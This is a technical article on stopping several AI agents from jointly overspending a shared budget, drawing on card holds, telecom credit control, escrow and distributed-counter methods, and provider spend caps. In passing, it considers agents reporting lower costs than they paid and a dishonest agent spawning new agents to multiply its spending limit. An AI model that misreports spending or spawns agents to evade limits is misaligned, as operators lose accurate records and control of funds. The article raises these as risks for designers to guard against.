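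The networks also charge for neglected holds. In the US, Visa's fee applies to approvals that it can't match to a completed purchase. Mastercard introduced a similar fee in Europe in October 2026, for holds that the merchant neither clears nor fully reverses within 30 days. The fee is 0.28%, or €0.70 on a €250 hold. That is a weak incentive, but it falls on the merchant, who can release the money that the customer can't use.

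For a group of agents, even 24 hours is a long time. If a ticket costs $200 against a $250 hold, the airline can leave the extra $50 on hold until the next day, by which time the other agents may have given up. A company that keeps its own ledger can settle the reservation as soon as the agent has a confirmed price, without waiting for the airline.

### Charges that a card hold does not limit

The issuer checks the available funds when it approves a hold, but the final charge can be higher. Restaurants are the standard case. A restaurant authorizes a $40 bill, the customer adds an $8 tip, and the final charge is $48. Suppose two agents each book a $250 team dinner on a card with $500 available. The issuer approves both bills, which uses up the $500. If each group then adds a 20% tip, the final charges total $600, which is $100 more than the card had available.

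Online grocery orders can exceed their authorization in a similar way. Visa's *Expanded Eligibility for Estimates and Incremental Authorizations* (2019) describes a 15% tolerance that lets a store authorize an order at $100 and clear it at $115, for example to include a tip. A store that uses an incremental authorization at any point in the order loses the tolerance and must request approval for the full amount. A purchase in a foreign currency can also cost more than the hold, because the issuer converts the hold at one day's exchange rate and the charge at another's.

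Some charges arrive without prior approval. Visa's rules let a merchant complete a sale without it if the amount is below a threshold called the floor limit. They also make exceptions for public transport fares, purchases aboard a vehicle in transit, and sales made while the merchant can't reach the network. That last exception belongs with the argument for recording spending afterwards.

Issuers can dispute charges that lacked a required authorization, exceeded the authorized amount or arrived too late, and since 2024 a single Visa rule has covered all three. But a dispute begins after the charge has reached the account and determines which bank bears the loss, so it doesn't prevent the spending. If a company gives its agents a card with a $500 limit, the limit applies to approvals, and the final charges can still exceed it.

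A hold at a fuel pump comes closer to a real limit because the pump can stop. The station requests a fixed amount before anyone knows how much fuel the driver will take. If the issuer approves only $40 because the account contains no more, the station may sell up to $40 of fuel. Visa's guide says that a merchant using this type of authorization must stop the sale at the authorized amount and can't request an increment. The final charge then can't exceed the hold, a condition the ledger's rule depends on.

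### Prepaid phones, where several sessions share one account

Prepaid mobile service is a closer precedent for a group of agents. A customer can make a call and download data at the same time, and both draw on one balance. The operator's equipment also measures the service during delivery and can cut it off.

*Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), published as RFC 8506, sets out the internet standard for holding an estimated amount and settling later. Diameter is a protocol that network equipment uses to identify customers and account for their usage. In the standard, a credit-control server manages the customer's account, and credit-control clients sit in the equipment that provides calls or data. Before a service starts, the client requests credit, and the server reserves money and grants a quota, such as a number of minutes or megabytes. When the customer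 has used the quota, the client reports the usage and requests more. The server deducts the cost and makes a new reservation if the balance allows. At the end of the session, the client sends a final report, and the server returns whatever is left of the last reservation.

Suppose a customer has $5, calls cost 10 cents a minute and data costs 50 cents a megabyte. The quotas in this example are invented, and how large real quotas should be is a separate question.

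| Event | Spent | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call starts, and the server grants 10 minutes | $0.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| A download starts, and the server grants 4 MB | $0.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| The call has used 10 minutes and gets 10 more | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| The download has used 4 MB and gets a last 2 MB | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| The customer hangs up after 4 more minutes | $3.40 | $1.00 | $0.60 |

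Neither session needed information about the other. In the fourth row, the server grants only 2 MB because the call has reserved the rest of the money, and the server marks this quota as final. Once the customer has used a final quota, the equipment must end the session, redirect the customer to a page for adding money, or restrict access to certain services. When the call ends and frees 60 cents, the server can prompt the download's client to report its usage and request another quota. The standard includes such prompts partly so that service can resume as soon as a customer adds money.

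A quota can also have a time limit. When the time runs out, the client must report its usage and request a new quota, even if the customer has used very little. The client should make its requests well before the quota ends, so that the customer doesn't notice an interruption.

Bertz and colleagues state explicitly that reported usage should never cost more than the reservation, a condition that card holds often fail to meet. If the price is about to change during a session, the server should therefore assume the worst case. For example, if a call is about to go from 10 to 20 cents a minute, a $1 reservation should buy five minutes instead of ten.

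When an account has many small reservations, one service may run out of credit while another has some unused. The standard calls this credit fragmentation. To avoid it, the server can give one client a pool that several services share. Each service has a multiplier that converts its units into the pool's units. In the standard's example, one service costs $1 per megabyte and has a multiplier of 10, and another costs $0.50 and has a multiplier of 5. If the server grants 4 MB of each, the pool contains 4 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 60 units. The customer can spend them on 6 MB of the first service, 12 MB of the second or any mixture, and the client must ask for more when the pool is empty. This works because one client counts all the usage. A program that runs several AI agents could likewise reserve one amount for all of them and keep the count itself, as long as it updates the count atomically.

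Besides reservations, the standard has direct debiting, in which the server deducts the price in a single step and keeps no record of an open session. This suits a one-time purchase at a known price. Operators can therefore use direct debits for some services and reservations for others on the same account.

Small quotas work for phones because a call can stop after any minute. They also work for an agent's model use, because a long task consists of many model calls and the agent can pause between them to report what it has spent and reserve more. But an agent can't buy a plane ticket in parts, so it has to reserve the whole fare first, as a hotel reserves the full estimated bill.

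### Reserve, act and commit in software for AI agents

Cycles (2026) is an open protocol that applies the same sequence to AI agents. Before an agent calls a model or uses a paid tool, it asks a Cycles server to reserve the estimated cost. After the work, it settles the actual cost, which the protocol calls committing. In one documentation example, an agent reserves $0.005 for a model call and commits $0.0042, so $0.0008 returns to the budget.

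A reservation can count against several nested budgets and, like a debit, applies to all of them or none. It lasts 60 seconds by default, compared with ten days for a hold on a remote card purchase, and the agent can extend it while the work continues.

Each request carries a key that the agent chooses. If the connection fails before the answer arrives, the agent can resend the request with the same key, and the server returns the original reservation instead of making a second one. Commits work the same way, so a retry can't charge the budget twice. This protects the ledger against the kind of duplicate that the Qantas customers saw on their accounts, but an agent that repeats a booking can still buy two tickets.

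Cycles also has an optional request that checks whether a purchase would fit the budget but reserves nothing. Five agents that rely on it can all get a positive answer for the same $500. The Cycles specification therefore requires clients to make a reservation if they need protection against simultaneous spending.

The protocol lets operators choose what happens when the actual cost exceeds the reservation. By default, it rejects the commit, but the agent has already spent the money, so the ledger omits a real charge. Operators can instead have the protocol accept the excess if the remaining budget covers it, or accept it as debt up to an overdraft limit.

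The overdraft option has its own race condition. Suppose the overdraft limit is $50 and two agents each commit $40 more than they reserved. If the commits arrive together, each can pass the check against a debt of zero, and the debt reaches $80. According to the documentation, the check is not atomic across commits, and this is acceptable because the actions have already happened. Once the debt exceeds the limit, the server refuses all new reservations until an operator adds money. An atomic check would have kept the ledger's debt within $50, but it could not have undone either purchase.

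It is better to keep the charge from exceeding the reservation. For model calls, a Cycles server can approve a request with a cap on tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. If the program passes the cap to the model provider, and the reservation covers the input and the longest permitted output, the charge stays within the reservation. For tickets, the booking service that holds the card details can refuse any fare above the reserved amount.

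Cycles depends on accurate reports. A card issuer gets the final amount from the merchant, and a mobile operator measures usage with its own equipment, but a Cycles server sees only the cost that the agent reports. If an agent buys a ticket for $250 and commits $200, the ledger overstates the remaining budget by $50. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by taking the cost from the provider's response or the airline's receipt instead of from the language model. Cycles also began only in February 2026 and is mainly a specification. Its guarantee that simultaneous reservations can't exceed a budget applies only to servers that implement the atomic step correctly.

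A newer proposal, *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), distinguishes an action that never reached the outside world from one whose outcome is unknown. If an agent's program crashes before it contacts the airline, the ledger can safely return the $250. If the connection drops just after the agent presses "pay", the airline may or may not have sold a ticket, so the ledger should keep the money reserved until someone finds out.

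## The case for dividing the budget in advance

Agents that share a single ledger must reach it before they can spend, whether it debits exact prices or reserves estimates. If the ledger is slow, they wait, and if it is unreachable, they have to stop or spend unchecked. An agent that already has its own share of the budget avoids both problems because it checks each purchase against that share, which no other agent can spend.

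As long as the shares add up to no more than $500 and no agent exceeds its own, the limit holds for any number of agents, spending in any order, whether or not they can communicate. Suppose London's share is $300, Singapore's is $200, and the link between their ledgers fails. Each can still approve one ticket, and spending stops at $400 instead of $800. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can safely keep spending during a partition only if someone divided the budget beforehand.

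Dividing the budget also reduces the load on busy accounts. If the organisation gives each of its 50 teams a monthly share, the organisation's row needs only 50 debits a month instead of 500 a second, and the other debits go to the teams' rows.

A third advantage is that one faulty agent can't use up the whole budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a research system with four agents and no spending limit. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and after eleven days the bill was $47,000. A shared limit would have stopped them sooner, but only after they had spent the other two agents' money. With the budget divided in advance, they could have spent only their own shares.

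### O'Neil's escrow method

The idea of setting aside part of a quantity goes back at least to 1986, when O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, looked for a way to run long database transactions without shutting other users out. In one of his examples, a customer asks a clerk what ten gross of widgets would cost, the clerk works out the discount and delivery charge, and the customer thinks it over. The database can't lock the stock record for that long, but without a lock someone else may buy the widgets first. An agent that compares flights for 40 seconds has the same problem with a shared budget.

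O'Neil's solution is to set aside only the amount requested. For each stored quantity, the database tracks the lowest and highest values that could result, depending on which pending transactions commit. It grants a request only if the lowest value would satisfy the condition attached to that request and those attached to earlier ones. The transaction can then commit later, whether the others commit or abort. An older technique, Fast Path, repeated the test at commit, so a transaction could do all its work and then fail.

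O'Neil's example starts with a stock of 100:

| Event | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| No transactions are pending | 100 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 asks for 50, if at least 20 will remain. Refused, because 0 might remain | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 sets aside 20, on condition that at least 30 will remain | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 asks for 20 more. Refused, because 10 might remain | 30 | 100 |
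| Transaction 3 prepares to add 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Transaction 1 commits | 30 | 80 |
| Transaction 2 aborts | 50 | 80 |
| Transaction 3 commits | 80 | 80 |

The 30 units from transaction 3 count towards the highest value immediately, but towards the lowest only when the transaction commits. A budget should treat refunds the same way, so that agents can't spend a $200 refund before it arrives.

For a budget, the lowest possible balance is the limit minus settled charges and open reservations, so checking a request against it is the same test a ledger uses when it holds an estimate. The highest possible balance determines whether a refusal is final. When two agents have reserved the whole $500, the ledger has to refuse a third, but the highest possible balance is still $500, so that agent should try again later. Once both purchases settle at $200, the lowest and highest balances are both $100,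 and an agent that needs $200 can give up. O'Neil preferred refusing requests immediately to making them wait, because waiting transactions can block one another, and finding such deadlocks can take an impractical amount of computation.

A transaction can also set aside more than it needs right away, which O'Neil compares to taking an advance on travel expenses. It uses the advance bit by bit, and the database takes back the remainder when the transaction ends. Until then, the advance works like a private share.

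### Moving shares between separate ledgers

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, point out that O'Neil designed his method for a single database system. Their protocol, first described in a technical report of the same name (Barbara and Garcia-Molina, 1991), divides the allowable changes between separate databases. In their example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base agrees to keep at least 50, it can send away up to 30 without consulting the other.

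The bases can move these limits as their needs change, as long as they do it in a safe order. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also give an example with a project budget. Headquarters stores the budget, which is 20, and the project site stores its expenses, which are 0. Both start with a limit of 10, so the site can spend up to 10 and headquarters can cut the budget to as little as 10 without asking the other. If the site needs to spend 15, headquarters must first commit to keeping the budget at 15 or more and tell the site, which can then raise its own limit to 15. If the message gets lost, neither side can use the 5 units between 10 and 15, but expenses still can't exceed the budget.

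To move $100 from London to Singapore, London has to reduce its share before Singapore increases its own. While the message is on its way, neither share includes the $100. Both offices can keep buying tickets within their current shares without locking each other's ledgers.

Each message gives the size of the change, for example "raise your limit by 5", so messages can arrive in any order. However, a program that applied the same increase twice would add money that isn't in the budget, so it has to discard duplicates.

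### How a Bounded Counter works

Running totals make repeated messages harmless. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) uses them in the Bounded Counter, a number that several data centres can change at the same time without crossing a limit. In the paper's example, the number starts at 40 and must stay at 10 or above. That leaves 30 rights to subtract 1, and each of the three copies of the number gets ten.

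The first five rows below lead to a state that Balegas and colleagues show. The refusal and the transfer after it are invented.

| Event | Rights at copy A | Rights at copy B | Rights at copy C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| A subtracts 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| B subtracts 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 31 |
| C subtracts 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 29 |
| B adds 1, which creates a right | 5 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
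| A user asks A to subtract 8, and A refuses | 5 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| C transfers 3 rights to A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 30 |
| A subtracts 8 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 22 |

Copy A refuses the request at first because it has only 5 of the 20 rights. The programmer can then let the request fail or fetch rights from another copy.

Each copy calculates its own rights from four totals:

rights = added here + received from other copies − given to other copies − subtracted here.

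In the published example, copy A created the original 30 rights by adding 30 to the minimum of 10, then gave 10 to each of the other two copies. After its first subtraction, of 5, it has 30 + 0 − 20 − 5 = 5 rights left.

A copy's information about the others may be out of date, but its count of its own rights is never too high. It records every subtraction and transfer it makes, so those figures are always current. The count can be too low if the copy hasn't yet received the record of rights that another copy sent it. When copies exchange records, they keep the larger figure for each total. Totals never fall, so the larger figure is always the newer one, and receiving the same message twice changes nothing.

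Each copy still has to handle its own requests one at a time. Otherwise two subtractions could use the same rights, repeating the check-then-spend race within a single share. An agent that owns $200 and starts two purchases in parallel needs the same protection.

During a partition, both sides can use the rights they hold but can't transfer any across the gap. If a data centre goes offline, its rights are unavailable until it returns. (Reclaiming the share of a data centre or agent that never returns is part of the question of when to release a reservation.)

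### Stranded money and how to divide the budget

The main disadvantage of dividing the budget is that one agent can run short while others still have money. If five agents get $100 each, they can't exceed the $500 limit, but none of them can buy a $200 ticket. In one of Khan's tests, three agents split a small cap equally, and none could make even one model call because each share was too small.

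How much money is stranded depends on how the operator divides the budget. Suppose one of the five agents needs a $200 flight and the other four each need a $75 train ticket, for a total of $500. The operator expects agent 1 to need the flight.

| Rule | Shares | Agent 1 flies, as expected | Agent 2 flies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 each | Four train tickets, no flight, $200 left over | The same |
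| Shares by expected need | $200 for agent 1, $75 for each of the others | All five tickets | Four train tickets, no flight, $200 left over |
| Small shares and a central reserve | $75 each, $125 in reserve | All five tickets, with one request to the reserve | The same |

With equal shares, the agents' leftover money adds up to exactly the price of the flight that was not bought. Shares based on expected need work only if the forecast is right. With a central reserve, the operator doesn't have to know in advance which agent will fly. Four agents buy their tickets without asking anyone, and the fifth takes $125 from the reserve for its flight. If the agents lose contact with the reserve, only the flight purchase fails.

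The reserve works well in this example because most of the purchases are small. If all five agents need $200 tickets, one can combine its $75 with the $125 in reserve. The other four have $300 between them, but none can buy a ticket with its own $75, so the group gets one ticket instead of the two a single ledger would have allowed. For purchases this large, the operator can keep the whole budget in the reserve, which is the same as having one ledger. Otherwise someone has to decide in advance which two agents will fly and give each of them $200.

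Agents or copies can also rebalance their shares as they go. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest doing so when one side gets close to its limit or has much more room than it needs. One side then gets a chosen fraction of the total room, such as half, and the other gets the rest. In the Bounded Counter, a copy that is running low requests half the difference between its share and that of a better-supplied copy, which gives away at most half of what it has per request.

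Balegas and colleagues make these transfers in the background, before anyone needs the rights. They ran one counter from 6,000 down to its limit, and only a few operations had to wait for a transfer. Waits became more frequent towards the end, when few rights were left.

Rules that even out the shares suit many small purchases but can block large ones. Suppose London has $300, Singapore has $200, and London buys a $200 ticket. London now has $100, and Singapore can still buy a ticket. If London then asks for half the difference, each ends up with $150 and neither can buy one. For plane tickets, it would be better to transfer money only when it gives the recipient enough for a particular purchase.

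Agents that ask for money at the same time can also cancel out one another's transfers. If five agents with $100 each ask a different neighbour for $100, and every neighbour agrees, each agent still has $100. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina describe a similar problem, in which one transaction obtains more room but another uses it before the first can try again. They solve this by reserving the new room for the transaction that asked for it. They also recommend that a database wait after repeated failures, because once all the room is gone, further requests only create work for the other database.

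### Budgets that agents pass on to other agents

AI agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and they can divide their budgets among those agents too. The basic rule in Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts is that the child agents' budgets can't total more than the parent's. The same rule applies if a child delegates further, so the allocations at every level stay within the original limit.

Ye and Tan list three ways to set the initial shares. The parent can divide the money equally, divide it by the expected difficulty of each task, or let the agents request amounts, subject to a cap. The parent typically reserves 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With a 10% reserve, the $500 travel budget gives five equal shares of $90. When an agent finishes, its unused money goes back to a common pool. This helps agents that start later, but does little for five agents that all start together.

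The test of the rule covered 50 research topics and used three agents to collect information, analyse it and write a report. In every run, the shares added up to no more than the total. But in one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. This didn't count as a violation because the rule limits what the parent hands out, not what each agent spends. The system checks usage only between model calls, so a single large call can take an agent over its share. Division protects the total only if every agent stays within its share. The three agents also worked one after another, so the test did not cover simultaneous spending.

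Another of their experiments suggests how much a private limit can reduce runaway spending. Two agents, a programmer and a reviewer, worked on 70 coding problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, they used 90% fewer tokens than with no token limit and up to six rounds. They solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The limited agents also received updates on their remaining budget, so the reduction can't be attributed to the token limit alone.

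If two agents delegate work to the same third agent and both pass on a claim to the same $100, the third agent has $100 to spend, not $200. Zhu and Wang's design therefore gives each share a traceable origin and removes it from the previous owner in the same step that transfers it.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits budgets this way. When an agent hands work to a child agent, the library gives the child an allowance and subtracts it from the parent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so if a parent with $500 gave a child −$100, the parent's own budget rose to $600. The two budgets still added up to $500, so a check on the sum alone would have passed, even though the parent could overspend by $100. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. A child also can't have an unlimited allowance for anything that is limited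 for its parent.

Concordat caps the length of a model's next answer at the number of tokens the agent has left, which reduces the kind of overrun that Ye and Tan observed. But it has no information about model prices, so the application has to report every charge to a dollar budget.

### Types that prevent a program from copying a budget

A share of the budget is safe only while one agent can spend it. In most programming languages a budget is an ordinary number, so a program can easily give the same $200 to two agents by mistake. Khan's library for the Rust programming language turns this mistake into a compile error, so the faulty program can't run.

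Rust keeps track of which part of a program owns each value. When a program passes a budget to a function, ownership moves to that function, and the program can't use the budget under its old name again. Types that allow each value to be used at most once are called affine. In the following simplified example, the amounts are in dollars:

```rust
let (flights, hotels) = budget.split(300, 200)?;

book_flight(flights);
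book_train(flights);         // error E0382: flights has moved
book_train(budget);          // error E0382: split used up budget
let copy = hotels.clone();   // error E0599: no clone method
```

Besides `split`, the library has `new` to create a budget, `merge` to combine two, and `spend`, which returns the remaining budget and a receipt. Each operation on an existing budget uses up the old value and returns a new one. Amounts are unsigned integers, so a program can't express a negative split like the one Concordat accepted. Khan wrote nine faulty programs to test these rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

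The compiler doesn't force a program to use its budget. If an agent finishes early and discards its share, that money goes unspent. A linear type, which requires the program to use every value exactly once, would prevent this. Khan chose affine types because a discarded budget can only lead to underspending.

The compiler cannot determine what a purchase will cost. Khan describes the benefit as "bookkeeping integrity, not a stronger cost guarantee". Suppose an agent owns $200 and reserves $150 for a hotel, which then charges $230. The program has used each part of the budget only once, so the compiler reports no error, but the agent has spent $30 more than its share. The program compares the estimate with the budget while it runs, and this check is only as accurate as the estimate. When Khan simulated the same method in Python with a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the cap with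 one model provider and 153% with another.

The protection also applies only within a single program. If one machine sends a share to another as a number, the receiving program can copy it, so the two machines still need a common record of who owns each share. Code that can create new budgets could bypass the limit, so Khan restricts `new` to code with a special permission.

Affine types also work with a central reserve. In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for AI agents, Khan gave four agents a common pool of $0.05. Each model call reserved money from the pool, and the agent could neither copy that reservation nor spend it twice. The agents spent $0.04 in total. The pool served requests in order of arrival, so one agent made 11 calls and another made only 2. Four equal shares would have limited each agent to $0.0125, but part of that money might have gone unused.

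## The case for recording spending afterwards and limiting the loss

Agents with their own shares can keep spending while out of contact, but they still have to refuse a purchase when the money is in another agent's share. Supporters of the fourth view accept that the group will sometimes exceed its limit. Agents spend based on the last balance they saw and record the charge afterwards, and the operator has to keep the possible overrun small enough to pay for.

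The argument starts from the harm of refusing purchases, which card payment data helps to measure. When a bank can't respond to a payment request, Visa decides on its behalf, traditionally by fixed rules that the bank chose in advance. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, these rules approve 67% of purchases, while banks approve 93% when they are available. If the purchases are otherwise similar, at least 26 in every 100 fail only because of the outage. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in 2019, the rules declined all 600,000 purchases. At the usual 93% rate, about 558,000 of them would have been approved. Although Visa published these figures to promote a product that raises approvals, the gap is large.

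An operator can make a similar comparison for agents. Suppose an unchecked purchase brings a net benefit *b* if the budget can cover it and a net loss *c* if it can't. If *q* is the chance that the money has already gone, approving is better than refusing when

*q* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

For a taxi ride with a benefit of $30 and a possible loss of $40, the agent should go ahead unless the chance of that loss is above 43%. If the possible loss is $1,000, the threshold drops to 3%.

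### Guesses and apologies

*Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) divides computing into memories, guesses and apologies. A memory is what one copy of a ledger has recorded. Any action based on it is a guess, because another copy may have recorded something different. An apology is what the business does when a guess turns out wrong. In the paper's example, a bank keeps two copies of an account, and both clear checks. Occasionally, together they clear more than the account holds, and the bank finds out too late to bounce a check. The rule against overdrafts then holds only with some probability, and the bank decides how much risk to take.

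The bank can take less risk where a mistake would cost more. In another of their examples, each copy clears checks below $10,000 by itself and consults all the other copies about larger ones. They advise sending each problem that needs an apology to a person, and writing software to handle it only when using people becomes too expensive. Even perfect coordination doesn't remove the need to apologise, because a bookseller's records may correctly show one copy of a book in stock before a forklift runs over it.

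Each copy of the ledger has to record individual purchases, not just balances, so that people can find out what went wrong. Suppose the link between London and Singapore fails when the travel budget is $500, and each office buys two $200 tickets. When the link returns, the copies combine their lists, use each purchase's unique number to remove duplicates, and subtract the $800 total, which correctly leaves −$300. If the copies had recorded only balances, both would have shown $100, which could have hidden the overspending.

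### Cash machines and the limit on offline losses

*CAP Twelve Years Later* (Brewer, 2012) describes how cash machines apply this idea. A bank could block all withdrawals when a machine loses contact, but it earns more if the machine keeps working. Modern machines therefore switch to a stand-in mode that allows net withdrawals up to a limit, which might be $200. When contact returns, the bank adds up the transactions. If the balance is below zero, it charges a fee and expects the customer to repay the money.

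The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of disconnected points, whether they are cash machines, agents or copies of a ledger. If *m* points each allow spending up to *k*, together they can spend at most

*m* × *k*.

If the budget had *R* left when they lost contact and nothing else draws on it, they can overspend by at most *m* × *k* − *R*. If other purchases use up *R* in the meantime, the overspending can reach *m* × *k*. The length of the outage and the number of purchases don't change these maximums unless the local limits reset. If they reset daily, each further day offline adds another *m* × *k* to the maximum.

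When *m* × *k* is no more than *R*, and that money is set aside for the disconnected points, the local limits are ordinary shares and the group can't overspend. If London and Singapore each have a local limit of $250, they stay within the $500 budget, but London can buy only one ticket even if Singapore needs none. With limits of $400, London can buy two, but the company accepts that the offices may buy four between them and overspend by $300. Helland and Campbell call the first policy over-provisioning and the second over-booking, and point out that a business can move between the two while its copies are in contact.

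Local limits of $200 for each of the five travel agents would be no better than no protection. A limit of $20 each for taxis and meals is more useful, since the agents' total spending on these can't exceed $100.

### How card networks limit offline spending

Card networks use three devices, depending on where the connection fails. If the shop can reach the network but the network can't reach the issuer, the network uses stand-in approval:

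1. The network sends the request to the issuer and waits for a set time.
2. If no answer arrives in time, the request goes to a stand-in system. A slow issuer therefore gets the same treatment as an unreachable one.
3. The stand-in system compares the purchase with limits set in advance, such as a daily total.
4. It approves or declines the purchase, and the issuer is liable for everything it approves.

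Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require issuers of its cards to use this service. An issuer may set daily limits above the network's minimum but not below it, so it has to accept some risk. Since 2020, Visa has offered a machine-learning model as an alternative to fixed rules. The model learns from issuers' past decisions and matches them more than 95% of the time. According to Visa, most declines come from causes such as activity limits and low balances, not suspected fraud. The model has to infer these causes from the card's history, so its decisions are still guesses, though better than those made by fixed rules.

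The second device is the floor limit, which applies when the shop's own terminal is offline. Adyen's *Offline payment* describes it as a maximum for each purchase. It does not cap the total, since a customer could make ten purchases just below the limit or visit ten shops. Terminals can therefore add other checks. ID TECH's *Terminal risk management* mentions a list of blocked cards and a counter that periodically sends a purchase online, and Pay.nl's *Offline pinnen* mentions a check for many purchases in a short time.

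The third device, a set of counters on the card's chip, does limit the total. *Credit card details help* describes counters for the number of offline transactions and for their combined amount. When a counter reaches its upper limit, the card requests online approval. If the terminal can't go online, EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing during Communication Disruption* (2016) allows approval only when the purchase is within both the terminal's limit and the card's. Otherwise the terminal should decline it or, if the merchant permits, defer the authorization. The table shows a card with an invented offline total of $100, used at terminals with a floor limit of $50.

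| Offline purchase | Result | Offline total on the card |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Approved | $40 |
| $60 | Declined, because it is above the floor limit | $40 |
| $45 | Approved | $85 |
| $20 | Declined, because the total would reach $105 | $85 |

Each card stores its own counters, so *m* is the number of cards, however many terminals are offline. Five such cards can spend at most $500 offline. The issuer has to accept these purchases under Mastercard's rules, so it needs to choose the limits carefully. According to Cryptomathic's *Mastering offline card updates*, Mastercard recommends that, from 2027, issuers be able to change the limits on cards already in use.

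An AI agent that types a card number into a website doesn't use the chip, so these counters don't limit its spending. The operator has to keep an equivalent count in software that the agent can't change.

### Google Ads and the daily budget

Google Ads lets advertisers exceed a daily budget. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, an advertiser with a typical campaign pays at most twice the daily budget on one day and at most 30.4 times that budget in a month, 30.4 being the average number of days in a month. A budget of $5 a day can therefore cost $10 on a busy day, but no more than $152 in a month.

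Advertisers can't opt out of overdelivery, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, and campaigns billed per conversion, such as a sale, have no daily limit. If Google shows more ads than the monthly limit covers, it credits the advertiser for the extra cost. Its reports list the "served cost" and the "billed cost" separately.

Google can promise an exact limit on the bill because it both shows the ads and charges for them. When its systems overspend, it can absorb the excess. An airline, by contrast, expects a travel company to pay for every ticket, even if the company's ledger was out of date.

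### TokenOps and its local count

Microsoft's TokenOps checks a local count by default, which saves a network round trip on each model call. It sends the actual cost to the shared ledger just after the call, but Microsoft doesn't give a maximum for the overspending this delay allows. A run that stays within one process avoids the problem because the program can read the run's total from memory with almost no delay.

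TokenOps tries to slow spending before a run reaches its limit. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and shortens the prompt. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, it limits the length of the answer or stops the run. Once a run has stopped, an operator has to restart it.

In Microsoft's tests, 26 of 27 runs finished within their budgets, compared with 18 of 27 without any controls. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. These results support having controls, but they don't compare the local count with a strict check. (The discussion of how much agents overspend covers tests of other tools that check after a call.)

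### Alerts and hard stops from providers

Model providers and cloud platforms also measure spending after it happens. Some of their controls only send an alert, while others stop further use. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both types for its API. Older advice may describe only the alerts. For example, a user in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes an earlier policy under which calls continued after a project exceeded its budget.

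*Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a newer control, still in preview, that covers one service in one project. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* describes a control for teams that share an agent on the company's data platform.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification, and calls continue | None stated |
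| OpenAI hard limit | Calls fail with an error | "Not instantaneous", so spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Gemini project spend cap | Google enforces the monthly cap | About ten minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Google blocks further billable use until someone lifts the block. Fixed charges continue | Minutes for AI services |
| Snowflake shared budget | Snowflake runs a procedure that the customer wrote, such as one that removes access | Up to two hours with the low-latency option, otherwise up to eight |

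The delays matter more when agents spend quickly. The group in the earlier example spends $6 a minute, so it would spend $60 during a ten-minute delay, $720 during a two-hour delay and $2,880 during an eight-hour delay. Snowflake suggests an alert at 80% of the budget to give people time to react. On a $500 budget, this group would spend the last $100 in less than 17 minutes. The alert could arrive after the money is gone, because it depends on the same periodic calculation as the hard stop.

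Real bills can grow at a similar rate. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported deleting all the access keys and still seeing charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes.

Prepayment doesn't always prevent overspending either. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, usage from large batch jobs can reach the meter up to ten minutes late. One job finished before the meter registered its cost, leaving the user's balance negative. OpenAI also warns business customers who use ChatGPT credits that requests already in progress can leave a small negative balance.

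### Irreversible, deliberate and very fast spending

Correcting an overspend costs little if the company can undo the purchase. Suppose the five travel agents have bought five $200 tickets, and the airline charges $25 to cancel one. If the company cancels three, it spends $475, including $75 in fees, which is within the $500 budget. If the tickets are non-refundable, the company remains $500 over budget. Model calls can't be undone either, but a mistaken call usually costs cents.

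For actions that are hard to undo, Brewer suggests recording the intention and carrying it out once the connection is restored. An online shop can accept an order and charge the card later, and the customer may not notice the delay. A travel agent could queue a ticket request, although the fare may rise before it can buy the ticket. Helland and Campbell would rely on local stock records for a popular novel but require strict coordination for a seller's only Gutenberg Bible.

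Deliberate overspending is harder to contain. Brewer describes a fraud called check kiting, in which a customer withdraws money from several branches before the branches can communicate, then flees. The bank may recover the money through legal action. Helland and Campbell assume that a component either works correctly or stops, which excludes deliberate misbehaviour.

The limit of *m* × *k* still holds against a dishonest agent if the agent can't increase *m*. But if it can start new agents, and each receives a fresh $20 limit, fifty new agents can spend $1,000. New agents should therefore draw on the limit of the agent that created them. The bank's remedy doesn't carry over either, because an AI agent has no money of its own with which to repay an overdraft. Its operator has to pay. (Sellers that deliver goods before payment settles take on some of this risk themselves.)

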